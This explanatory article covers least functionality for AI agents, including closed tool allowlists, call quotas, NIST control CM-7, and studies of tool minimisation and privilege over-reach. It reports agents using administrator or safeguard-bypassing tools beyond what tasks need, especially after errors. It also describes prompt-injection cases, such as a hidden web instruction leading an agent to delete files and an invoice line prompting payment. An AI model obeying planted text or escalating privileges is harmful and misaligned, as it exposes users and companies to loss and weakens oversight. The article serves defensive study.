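# Least functionality for AI agents: closed-by-default tool sets and quotas on tool calls

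## What least functionality means, and what an AI agent changes

Least functionality is the computer security rule that a system should be able to do only what its job requires. An administrator who follows it removes or disables every function the job doesn't need, so that attackers cannot misuse those functions and honest users cannot trigger them by mistake. The usual statement of the rule is in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue of safeguards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as Special Publication 800-53.

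An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, inside software that lets it call tools, read the results and act again. A tool is a function the agent can ask the software to run, such as reading a file or sending an email. Least functionality for agents consists of two measures. The tool set is closed by default, so every tool is unavailable until someone allows it for the task. A quota limits how many times the agent may call the tools it has.

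Suppose a company gives its accounts department an agent with 40 tools. One of the agent's tasks is to enter supplier invoices in the ledger, which requires three tools: `read_invoice`, `lookup_supplier` and `post_entry`. Another is to pay invoices that a manager has approved, which requires `schedule_payment`. The other 36 tools came with the systems the company connected, and they send email, edit supplier records, export reports and so on. Most agents of this kind would have all 40 tools available all day, but under least functionality the agent that enters invoices has only the three it needs for that task.

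### How an agent calls a tool

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a set of tools and a context. The context is the text of the job so far: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and every tool call with its result. A fourth part, the harness, is the ordinary software that connects the other three. When a clerk asks the accounts agent to enter the day's invoices, the following happens.

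1. The harness puts together the context. Besides the instructions and the clerk's request, it contains a definition of each available tool, with the tool's name, a description of what it does and the arguments it takes.
2. The model processes the whole context and outputs text. That text is either a final answer or a tool call, for instance `read_invoice` with a file name as its argument.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the function.
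4. The harness adds the result, here the text of the invoice, to the context.
5. The harness runs the model again on the longer context. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer.

The model does not run anything itself. It outputs text, which cannot affect the ledger until the harness acts on it, so ordinary software can always check a call and refuse it before it takes effect.

At step 4, the supplier's invoice and the company's instructions are both in the same input, and the model has no separate channel for each.

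Tool definitions often come from outside the company that runs the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI developer Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a server offer tools to any agent whose harness supports the protocol. The harness fetches the server's list of tools, puts their definitions in the model's context and sends the model's calls back to the server. This makes it very easy to add more tools than the agent needs. Connecting to an accounting system can add twenty tools when the agent needs only three, and whoever runs the server can add more later.

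### Two principles from 1975

The reasoning behind least functionality is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for multi-user computers. Two of them matter most here.

Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or an error. They also noted that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. They compared the principle to the military's "need to know" rule.

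Fail-safe defaults, an idea Saltzer and Schroeder credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, means that access is denied by default and the system's rules list the conditions under which it is allowed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which never lets outsiders in and lets insiders out only in an emergency.

The argument for this default is that people who write rules will make mistakes, and this default makes those mistakes easier to notice. If they forget an entry in a list of what is allowed, a legitimate user is refused and complains, and the administrator fixes the list within the day. If they forget an entry in a list of what is forbidden, access that should be closed stays open, and the mistake can go unnoticed for years because nobody uses that access in normal work. Saltzer and Schroeder added that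 the designers of any large system will have thought too little about some of the objects in it, so the default that covers those objects should be the safe one.

They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design breaks one, the designers should check that any resulting trouble is harmless or that they have dealt with it.

Least functionality is not one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. They were concerned with which programs may read or change stored information, whereas least functionality concerns what the system can do at all. But their principles extend easily to functions: a system that treats the ability to use a function as a privilege, and denies it by default, has a closed tool set.

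### The text of CM-7

Least functionality is control CM-7 in the NIST catalogue, under configuration management. It requires an organization to configure a system to provide only the capabilities essential to its mission, and to prohibit or restrict the use of functions, ports, protocols, software and services that the organization names. NIST leaves both lists for the organization to fill in, which is sensible because the catalogue has to cover systems as different as a payroll server and a radar station. But this means CM-7 contains no test of what counts as essential, so an accounts department can comply on paper by declaring all 40 tools essential.

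In its discussion of the control, NIST notes that systems come with functions switched on that the organization may not need. It adds that running several services from one component is convenient but riskier than running one. Where feasible, organizations should limit each component to a single function. For agents, that last suggestion is rather demanding, because it would favour one agent for entering invoices and a separate one for paying them.

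CM-7 has nine numbered enhancements, which are stricter or more specific versions of the control that an organization can add. Under CM-7(4), the organization lists the programs that may not run and allows all others. Under CM-7(5), it lists the programs that may run and blocks the rest under a "deny-all, permit-by-exception" policy. Both enhancements require the organization to review and update its list at intervals it sets.

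For agents, the difference is clearest when the tool set changes. Suppose the operator of the accounting server adds a forty-first tool, `delete_supplier`. If the agent is restricted by a list of forbidden tools, it can use the new tool immediately, until somebody notices and forbids it, whereas an allowlist, which is a list of permitted tools, blocks the new tool until somebody decides to permit it. The 1975 argument applies here too, and it is stronger when outsiders can add tools overnight.

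CM-7(5) covers software programs and does not mention agents or their tools, but it can be extended to them fairly easily. NIST notes that an organization may control software at finer levels, including application programming interfaces and scripts, and that the same idea can apply to user actions and websites. A tool call closely resembles all of these. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, also uses the rule in AI security. It would have AI developers apply strict allow-by-exception to any code that runs on machines with direct access to their most sensitive models.

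The summary here follows the wording of CM-7 in Release 5.1 of the catalogue, which is still the current wording. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 on 27 August 2025, but that release focuses on software updates and patches. CM-7 is not among the changed controls listed in NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page the agency still updates.

### Least functionality, least privilege and least agency

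People who write about agents often use "least privilege" for everything discussed so far. Kim and colleagues, for example, use it when they object that current agents have full access to all their tools and data by default. The broad term is fine for many purposes, but the narrower terms distinguish the different things a company can take away from an agent, and those restrictions fail in different ways.

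Under least functionality, the harness does not offer the accounts agent `schedule_payment` while the agent is entering invoices. Whatever the model outputs, no payment can go out through that tool, because the harness has no such tool to run.

The agent needs `lookup_supplier` for this task, so the tool is present, but the database account behind it has read-only rights. If the agent tried to use the tool to change a supplier's bank details, the database would reject the change. This is least privilege in the narrow sense, where the function exists and the actor holds only the rights the job requires. It would not stop the agent from reading far more supplier records than it should, because the tool is meant for reading them.

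On payment day the agent needs `schedule_payment` and the right to move real money to do its job. The company can still limit the agent's autonomy by making the tool work only after someone in the department has approved the payment. Least agency adds limits of this sort. The term is newer than the other two and means that an agent should have only the tools, rights and autonomy that its job requires.

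An approval step depends on the approver's attention, which may fade after dozens of payments in one afternoon. Leaving a tool off the agent's list requires no ongoing attention once the list is correct. But if the list omits a tool the agent legitimately needs, the agent can't do the task and the work stops. Security engineers call this a false denial.

### Why an unused tool is not dormant

In conventional software, the risk from an unneeded function is real but somewhat remote. An unused file-sharing service on a server does nothing until an attacker finds a way to reach it. NIST gives similar reasons for disabling unused ports and protocols, which are to prevent unauthorized connections and data transfers. The program itself still does what its programmers wrote. If no code in an invoicing program calls the payment function, text in an invoice can't make the program pay anyone unless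 it has a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

An agent has no such script. According to Kim and colleagues, text determines the agent's behaviour at run time, and that text may come from the user or from data that a tool returns. At each step the model can output a call to any tool defined in its context, so an agent that has `schedule_payment` can trigger a payment with a single output at any point in an invoice run, even if nobody has asked for one.

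This allows prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants text in data the agent will read, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent news. The agent searches the web and retrieves an attacker's page containing a hidden instruction to delete all the files on the user's computer. The agent also has a shell tool, which runs operating-system commands, and uses it to delete the files without the attacker ever having access to the computer.

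They trace the problem to the lack of separation between instructions and data. Ordinary computers can mark a region of memory as data, which prevents the processor from executing anything in it. A language model has no equivalent, because everything in the context can influence the next output.

The news summary needed only a search tool. If the harness had offered only that, the hidden instruction could at worst have caused a bad summary or a call to a tool that didn't exist. Limiting the tools protects the accounts agent in the same way. An invoice might contain a line in tiny type saying that the supplier's account has changed and that the balance is due today by transfer. That line is dangerous if the agent can call `schedule_payment`, but an agent with only the three tools for entering invoices can't move any money.

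An attacker can still do some harm through the tools a job requires, and a second example from Kim and colleagues shows this limit of least functionality. A user asks an agent to find the installation instructions for a program and follow them. The agent finds fake instructions and runs the attacker's commands in the shell. The job requires both the search tool and the shell, so there is no surplus tool to remove. Kim and colleagues call this data injection, because the attacker's text contains no orders to the agent, only false information for a task the user set. An invoice with an inflated total works the same way. The agent reads it with `read_invoice` and records it with `post_entry`, as it should.

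An agent can also take an unwanted action without an attacker's involvement. The model selects its next action probabilistically, so an agent might pay an invoice it has just entered simply because payment often comes next.

Kim and colleagues point out that training a model to ignore planted instructions, or telling it to in its standing instructions, works only with some probability, and that attackers have got round both methods. They prefer limits outside the model. Their system divides the agent into a trusted part and a part with restricted privileges, which handles any data an attacker could have written. In their tests on two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and AgentBench OS, the rate of successful attacks fell to zero. On a combined measure of completing tasks and withstanding attacks, their agent scored 55.67% on AgentDojo, compared with 27.84% for a standard agent, and 67.79%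 on AgentBench OS, compared with 2.63%.

These are good results for the general approach, but they don't isolate the effect of the reduced privileges, because the system also hides untrusted data from the trusted part and limits how that data can feed into privileged actions. A score of 56% also means that much of the work was either left undone or done unsafely.

The model also determines at run time how many calls the agent makes. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer, and nothing in the loop itself limits the number of calls before then. The closest provision in CM-7 is a remark under its second enhancement that an organization may restrict how many copies of a program run at the same time, which doesn't cap the total. Without a quota on calls, an accounts agent with exactly the three tools it needs could therefore post the same invoice to the ledger five hundred times, and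 every call would be to a permitted tool.

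## Which tools a task needs

Before closing the accounts agent's tool set, an administrator has to know which of the 40 tools the agent needs to enter an invoice. NIST's control CM-7 doesn't include a test for this, but for an agent one is fairly simple in principle. The administrator can remove a tool, run the task again and see whether the agent still completes it.

### Sufficient and minimal tool sets

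A tool set is sufficient for a task if the agent can complete the task with it. It is minimal if it is sufficient and removing any one tool makes the task fail. All 40 tools together are sufficient for entering invoices but far from minimal. The set of `read_invoice`, `lookup_supplier` and `post_entry` is minimal. The agent needs the first tool to see the invoice, the second to match it to a supplier, and the third to write to the ledger.

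"Can complete" needs a number, because an agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a system that computes tool sets automatically, define the necessity of a tool *t* as a difference between two success rates, where *S* is the set of other tools available:

necessity of *t* given *S* = P(success with *S* and *t*) − P(success with *S* alone)

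They measure both rates by running tasks with the tool available and with it withheld, resetting the test environment to the same starting state before each run. A necessity near zero means the task doesn't need the tool. A set of tools counts as sufficient if the success rate stays above a chosen threshold. That threshold has to be below 100%, since the agents in these tests completed only 79.4% of tasks even with every tool available.

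One test agent, an operations assistant with 47 tools, had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. With all of them, it succeeded in 93% of runs. The success rate fell to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files and to 8% without the tool for creating bug reports. Removing the terminal, a shell tool, made no measurable difference, although the agent had used it to search the logs in 31% of runs. Without it, the agent read a copy of the logs with the cloud-file tool instead. A company that built its allowlist from usage records would probably have kept the terminal, the most dangerous of these tools, for a task that didn't need it.

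The result of such a test depends on which other tools are present. Suppose the accounts agent has both `lookup_supplier` and `export_suppliers`, which lists every supplier record. If an administrator removes either one, the agent can still complete the task with the other, so both look unnecessary, but the task fails if both are removed. The administrator therefore has to remove tools one at a time and test again after each removal, and the order determines which of the two remains.

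### Counting effects instead of tools

A task can thus have several minimal sets, and they can differ greatly in what they allow. Suppose the accounting database holds the text of the invoices, the supplier records and the ledger, and one of the 40 tools is `run_query`, which executes any database command. The agent can enter an invoice with this tool alone, so the set that contains only `run_query` is sufficient. It is also minimal, because removing `run_query` would leave the agent with no tools.

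Among the sufficient sets, the administrator should pick the one with the smallest set of reachable effects, meaning every change and every disclosure of data that some sequence of permitted calls could cause. This is a better measure than the number of tools. Choosing `run_query` over the three narrow tools would mean fewer tools, but `run_query` can also change a supplier's bank details, erase the ledger or mark an unapproved invoice as approved, none of which the narrow tools can do.

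Sometimes no tool set is clearly the smallest. One set might let the agent email suppliers while another lets it edit their records, and the company then has to decide which could do more harm if misused. Tools can also have effects together that none of them has alone, because the output of one can become the input of another.

Luo and colleagues put a number on part of this. They mark as high-risk any tool that writes data, sends it outside or executes code. They then draw a graph with an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output can serve as the second's input. The "blast radius" is the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker can reach along the arrows after gaining control of one permitted tool's output, taking the worst case:

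blast radius = high-risk tools reachable from the entry tool ÷ all high-risk tools

In Luo and colleagues' comparison, one older method of deriving permissions from usage records left 21.4 tools per role and a blast radius of 58.6%. Another left fewer tools (19.0) but a slightly larger blast radius (61.7%). The effect was clearer when they switched off the part of their own system that plans against an attacker. The blast radius rose from 15.9% to 27.3%, while the success rate hardly changed.

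The blast radius is a useful measure of how far an attacker can get from one tool to the next, but it is still a count of tools. `post_entry` and `run_query` would each count as one high-risk tool, so the two ways of entering an invoice could get the same score. To tell the two ways apart, someone has to look at what each tool can do.

### General-purpose tools

A general-purpose tool, such as a database query tool or, probably most commonly, a shell, can do the work of many narrow ones. An allowlist that includes the shell restricts very little, because leaving out `delete_file` achieves nothing if the agent can run the shell command that deletes files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts "inventory-only restriction" among the common weaknesses of current systems. This kind of restriction reduces the number of tools the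 model sees but leaves each one with broad powers, whatever arguments the model supplies.

A short list of tools is weak evidence that an agent is restricted. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent deliberately built around a few basic tools that can be combined to do most of what larger tool sets do. For comparison, the paper counts 53 built-in tools in the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, of which 20 are base tools and 33 depend on conditions.

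A company can restrict the arguments of a general-purpose tool, for instance by limiting `run_query` to reading two named tables. Or it can replace the tool with narrow ones, which is safer but can make the agent much less capable. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss on questions about tables of data. Models either wrote and ran Python code or used a fixed set of 100 tools, most of which did one simple operation, such as computing the mean of a column. The tools could read the original data but not change it.

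On easy questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 98.8% with code and 97.3% with the narrow tools. On hard questions, it scored 94.0% with code and only 69.6% with the tools. The four best models needed about 16 tool calls on average for a hard question, which gave them many chances to go wrong. The comparison favours code somewhat, because K and colleagues kept only questions that several models had answered identically with code. They could confirm a solution using the narrow tools for only 85.1% of the hard questions. Newer models may also lose less accuracy when they switch from code to narrow tools. Still, the results suggest that a company can replace the general-purpose tool with little loss of accuracy on short, routine tasks like entering an invoice, but with a considerable loss on long ones.

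### Tools that do harm together

Some tools are dangerous only in combination. An agent that can read the payroll and send email can send everyone's salary to a stranger. Without a way to send data, it could reveal salaries only to the person using it, and without payroll access it would have no salaries to send. Surapani and colleagues use a similar example, reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, to argue that a check on each call must also take account of earlier calls.

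They also describe a subtler version, in which the agent combines information without breaking any rule. A personal assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts may infer a relationship between two people that no single source reveals, and restricting each tool separately can't prevent this.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper for the EuroMLSys workshop, describes a leak that involves no attacker. A user asks an agent to set up a new software project by copying a configuration file from another project. The file contains a private API key, which is in effect a password for an online service. Later, the user asks the agent to publish the new project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent copies the file with one tool and publishes the project with another, which leaks the key. Adam and colleagues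 saw this happen with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The task needs both tools, so any minimal set must include both. If the file had held only debugging settings, the same two calls would have been what the user wanted. No list of permitted tools can separate the harmful case from the harmless one, because they differ only in what the file contained.

Adam and colleagues argue that fixed rules could prevent such leaks only through blanket restrictions, such as an isolated environment without network access. These are restrictions that, they claim, users are "sure to disable quickly in order to meet their needs." They have no data on what users do, but the prediction is plausible, because an agent without network access can't publish the project, which is what the user has just asked for.

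Their alternative is to decide about the effects of each call separately:

1. A program analyses the tool's code in advance and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or sending data over the network.
2. The tool's developers put a small sandbox, a piece of code that enforces limits, around each operation that has an effect.
3. Before each call, the software that runs the agent compares the tool's effects with a policy for that call. It either refuses the call or passes the policy's limits to the sandboxes.

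The first step is necessary because a tool's description may omit some of the tool's effects. One tool in the tests was supposed to write a file, but it also sent usage statistics to an outside server.

Adam and colleagues tested the design on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. An agent without protection allowed everything, so it was right only in the three harmless cases. A sandbox with one fixed policy for all tools was also right in three cases. It stopped a file from being saved in the wrong folder, but it blocked a legitimate change to a settings file and missed both data leaks. Code analysis alone was right in five cases, and the full design was right in all six.

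This is very limited evidence, since Adam and colleagues chose the scenarios themselves and replayed recorded conversations. They also supplied the correct policy for each call, so in the GitHub case they told the system that the file contained a secret. Detecting the secret is arguably the harder problem.

### Tools needed only in some runs

The definition of a minimal set assumes that the task stays the same from run to run. In practice, new subgoals can appear along the way. The accounts agent can handle most invoices with its three usual tools, but if a supplier sends one in Swiss francs, it also needs `get_exchange_rate`, which nobody had thought to include.

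*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why it is harder to determine which tools a task needs for agents than for ordinary programs. A language model can compute so many kinds of functions that it represents all possible programs at once. There is also no developer to write the access rules, only a user who describes a task in plain language and may know nothing about security.

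The administrator could include every tool that any invoice might require, but the set would grow with each unusual case. The harness could instead add tools when a subgoal appears. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) favours this approach. It treats visible tools as authority the agent holds the whole time, and proposes granting high-risk tools only when the task requires them and someone has authorized their use.

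The second condition matters because an attacker can also create subgoals. For example, a line in an invoice stating that payment is due today could make `schedule_payment` look necessary. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that systems that derive permissions from a request in ordinary language may grant more than the user intended if the prompt is manipulated. A harness that adds any tool the model requests is therefore hardly more restrictive than one that offers all the tools from the start.

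Testing can also miss a tool that the agent needs only when another one fails. If `lookup_supplier` always works during testing, `export_suppliers` will have a necessity of zero and the administrator will remove it. If `lookup_supplier` later fails, the agent will have no other way to find a supplier. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that tool results vary less in their test environments than in real use, so their judgments of what an agent can do without may be too optimistic.

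In *InData*, K and colleagues took questions with a verified solution and compared each model's results when it had only the tools used in that solution with its results when it had all 100 tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | Questions | Only the tools in the verified solution | All 100 tools |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | Easy | 92.0 | 98.3 |
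| gpt-oss-120b | Hard | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Hard | 70.4 | 77.7 |
| xLAM-1B | Easy | 42.8 | 11.1 |

The small model xLAM-1B did much better with the short list. The two larger models did as well or better with all the tools, which K and colleagues attribute to the larger models' greater flexibility. A tool set taken from one successful run leaves the model no alternative if it approaches the question differently or makes a mistake.

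Whether to include a fallback should depend on its effects. A second read-only way to look up the same supplier adds almost no risk, so the administrator can allow it. `run_query` would also work as a fallback, but it would add every effect that the narrow tools were meant to exclude. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gives agents a comparable rule, which is to retry a failed tool or try others at the same privilege level before turning to a more powerful one.

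### What large tool sets do to accuracy and cost

Besides improving security, keeping a tool set small can make an agent more effective. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* defines "tool-space interference" as tools that are reasonable by themselves making an agent less effective when they are available together. Its example is a team of agents that can work with GitHub through a web browser, a command line or a dedicated MCP server. The system has to choose between the three at each step, and they can get out of sync. For instance, switching to another version of the code in the browser doesn't switch it on the command line.

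Microsoft's researchers also examined 1,470 MCP servers. Most offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256, and GitHub's own server offered 91. Tools on different servers often had the same name, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". The researchers cite a finding that large tool sets can reduce the performance of some models by up to 85%. They also cite OpenAI's advice to offer a model fewer than 20 functions at a time.

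Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports a similar number for Claude Code, which currently has about 20 tools. The bar for adding another is high, because each new tool gives the model one more option to consider. When users wanted help with Claude Code itself, the developers created a separate agent that looks up the answer and returns only that, so the main agent's context doesn't have to hold all the documentation. These choices were meant to keep the model effective. The main agent can still do a great deal with its 20 tools, because they give it access to the shell and the user's files.

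In a test reported in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model working on a public collection of tasks chose the correct tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640. In another comparison, offering the model 372 Alibaba Cloud tools used about 506,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per request on average, and choosing a tool took 55.7 seconds. Offering a shortlist of 15 used about 21,000 tokens, and choosing took 6.2 seconds. Most of the team work at Alibaba Cloud and built the system that produces the shortlist, so they had an interest in this result. But it is easy to explain why the full list uses more tokens and time, because the harness puts every tool definition into the context.

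The loss of accuracy is less certain for the strongest models. *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that irrelevant tools had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, while the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 declined markedly with more than 300 tools. In *GatewayBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 completed about as many tasks with 358 irrelevant tools as with 158. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) varied the proportion of misleading alternatives and found that they almost never led capable agents to use the wrong server. However, *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% of the time when the shortlist varied in length and was usually shorter.

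A company using a recent model probably won't lose much accuracy by connecting a few dozen tools it doesn't need, though it will pay for the extra tokens. The security argument for leaving them out doesn't depend on either effect. A model that always chose the right tool in ordinary use could still call `schedule_payment` after reading a planted instruction.

A shortlist also doesn't close the tool set by itself. In Li and colleagues' system, the agent can search the catalogue again and call other tools it finds there. The shortlist reduces the number of tools shown to the model at any moment, but separate access rules determine which tools it can call.

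### The objection from flexibility

Companies use agents largely because nobody has to specify every step in advance. If an administrator must predict which tools a task will need, the agent loses some of this advantage, and an ordinary program might work just as well. Surapani and colleagues accept that the value of agents lies in flexible execution, which they see as the reason developers give agents so many tools and such broad access from the start.

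Some of the evidence supports the objection. Without code, the models in *InData* did much worse on hard questions, and the larger models often did worse with only the tools from a verified solution. A list can also become outdated. Anthropic originally gave Claude Code a to-do list tool to keep the model on track, but the tool began to limit the models as they improved, and the developers replaced it.

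Surapani and colleagues answer that a company can restrict an agent at several levels, starting with its list of tools. The company can also check whether the current step requires the tool, which arguments are acceptable, how much data the tool should return and how much authority the agent may pass on to other agents. The accounts agent could keep using `run_query` to read any combination of invoices and suppliers, while the harness blocks every command that changes a record.

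A closed tool set also leaves the agent free to decide how to use the tools it has. With its three tools, the accounts agent can still deal with an unfamiliar invoice layout or a misspelled supplier name, which many ordinary programs couldn't handle. In Luo and colleagues' example, flexibility made the restriction less of a hindrance to the operations assistant, which found another way to read the logs when it had no terminal. The same flexibility becomes a problem if the remaining tools are too broad, because the agent may find another way to do what the administrator meant to prevent.

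These answers work best when a company can say in advance which effects a task should have. That is easy for entering invoices but much harder for developing software or investigating an unfamiliar fault. In those cases, a very short list will cause many false denials, and users may switch it off, as Adam and colleagues predict. Surapani and colleagues want researchers to judge restrictions by false denials, delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. For a programming agent, allowing the shell but limiting the folders and network addresses it can reach may well be better than requiring a narrow tool for every command.

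## Whether agents choose the least powerful tool when left to choose

If agents reliably used the least powerful tool that does the job, companies would have less reason to close their tool sets. Giving the accounts agent `run_query` would matter little if it always entered invoices with `post_entry`. It would be almost as good if the agent did so whenever its standing instructions told it to. Several research groups tested both possibilities in 2026. Most models sometimes used a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after an error. Instructions made this less common but did not eliminate it.

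### ToolPrivBench

The main test is ToolPrivBench, from *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each of its 544 scenarios has a user's request and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three are standard, and three have higher privilege, for instance because they use administrator rights, skip an approval step or read more data than the request concerns. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task, because using a powerful tool is reasonable if the weaker ones can't do the job.

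In one scenario, a user wants to raise a service's request limit in a test environment from 100 to 500. Three standard tools can do this, and so can `admin_api_config_override`, which bypasses the usual checks. The small open model Qwen3-4B called that tool first.

The agent has up to five turns. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being briefly unavailable, and the second succeeds. High-privilege tools work the first time. The agent has over-reached if it calls a high-privilege tool before it has tried all three standard tools.

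Six of the eleven models over-reached in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%), did so most often, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most models were more likely to use administrator rights or bypass a safeguard than to choose a tool that affected more users or systems than necessary.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-reach. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on a separate test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-reach rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because these scenarios contain no harmful requests. The user wants something ordinary, and the agent has permission to use every tool.

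### What happens after a tool fails

GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. These counts suggest that errors cause over-reach, but every scenario in the original test included errors, so there were no error-free scenarios for comparison.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of tool errors in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models, and on three of the models they also ran a version in which every tool worked the first time. Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors and 56.6% with them. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. Errors made no difference to the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, which often responded to an error by calling a tool that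 didn't exist.

Parkinson and colleagues also point out that the benchmark doesn't count a high-privilege call if the agent has already tried each standard tool once, even though a second call to any of them would have worked. This greatly lowers the over-reach rate for some models. Kimi K2.5 over-reached in 18.0% of scenarios by the benchmark's definition, but it used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%. Turning to another tool after three errors is understandable, since the agent can't be certain that a second attempt will succeed, but it gives the agent far more access than the task requires, so its next mistake could do more harm.

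Every standard tool in ToolPrivBench fails at first, but real tools fail much less often. The percentages therefore describe how agents respond when a tool fails, and a company shouldn't expect the same rates in normal use.

### Least-privilege instructions and privilege labels

The simplest remedy is to add a rule to the agent's standing instructions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested its retry-first rule, together with a request to prefer minimum permissions, on only three small Qwen models. These instructions reduced over-reach, but less so once standard tools had failed. The effect was even weaker in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026), where another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, reduced its rate of over-reach only from 45.2% to 41.2%.

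The rule worked better for Parkinson and colleagues, who also tested larger models. On Qwen3.5-397B, over-reach fell from 38.4% to 9.9%. They also tried a second remedy: they told the agent how powerful each tool was by labelling every tool description with a class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. For example, a standard tool for changing an employee's manager might be rated 3, and one that writes directly to the staff database might be rated 8. The agent was free to ignore the labels.

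Labels alone reduced over-reach, as the benchmark defines it, in seven of the eight models, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started at 1.5%, showed no measurable change. But in most models the labels mainly delayed the use of high-privilege tools. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the agent used a high-privilege tool at any point.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
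|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 74.4 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Adding labels to a plain instruction helps on most models. In one scenario, for example, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With neither labels nor the instruction, it tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a high-privilege tool. With labels alone, it tried all three standard tools before using the same high-privilege one. With both, it retried the first standard tool, which worked. The labels show which tools are weaker, and the instruction gives the model a reason to keep using them.

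The content of the labels matters, but the labels don't have to be perfect. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with each tool's typical response time, over-reach didn't fall significantly on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 it rose by 12.1 points. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the labels were random. A model may also follow a wrong label, so the labels have to come from a source that an attacker can't edit, which may not be true of an MCP server that describes its own tools.

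Using high-privilege tools less often isn't always an improvement, because an agent can do so by giving up on tasks. Labels cut Llama-3.1-8B's task completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%. With neither the instruction nor the labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe but leaves the user's task unfinished. Claude and GPT-5.2 both completed more tasks without a high-privilege tool when given the instruction alone than when given both the instruction and the labels.

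### Training the preference into the model

Developers can also train a model to prefer weaker tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the researchers first showed small Qwen models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing with standard tools and penalized them for escalating early. Over-reach by Qwen3-8B fell sharply, with little loss on general tests, but the model still over-reached in 27.0% of scenarios.

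The training may not carry over to unfamiliar tools. Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks of their own. On new tasks in the same environment, the model finished safely in 98.5% of runs, up from 64.4% before training. On ToolPrivBench, its rate of over-reach only fell from 45.2% to 45.0%. The trained model did respond better to a least-privilege instruction than it had before, and further training on tasks modelled on ToolPrivBench lowered the rate with that instruction to 26.7%. Tu and Tu conclude that such training can complement permission checks but can't replace them.

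### Newer models and real products

Parkinson and colleagues drafted their labels with Claude Sonnet 5.5 but tested the older Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.2 is no longer recent either. It is reasonable to expect newer models to do better. The evidence on them comes from different tests, so their rates can't be compared directly with those from ToolPrivBench.

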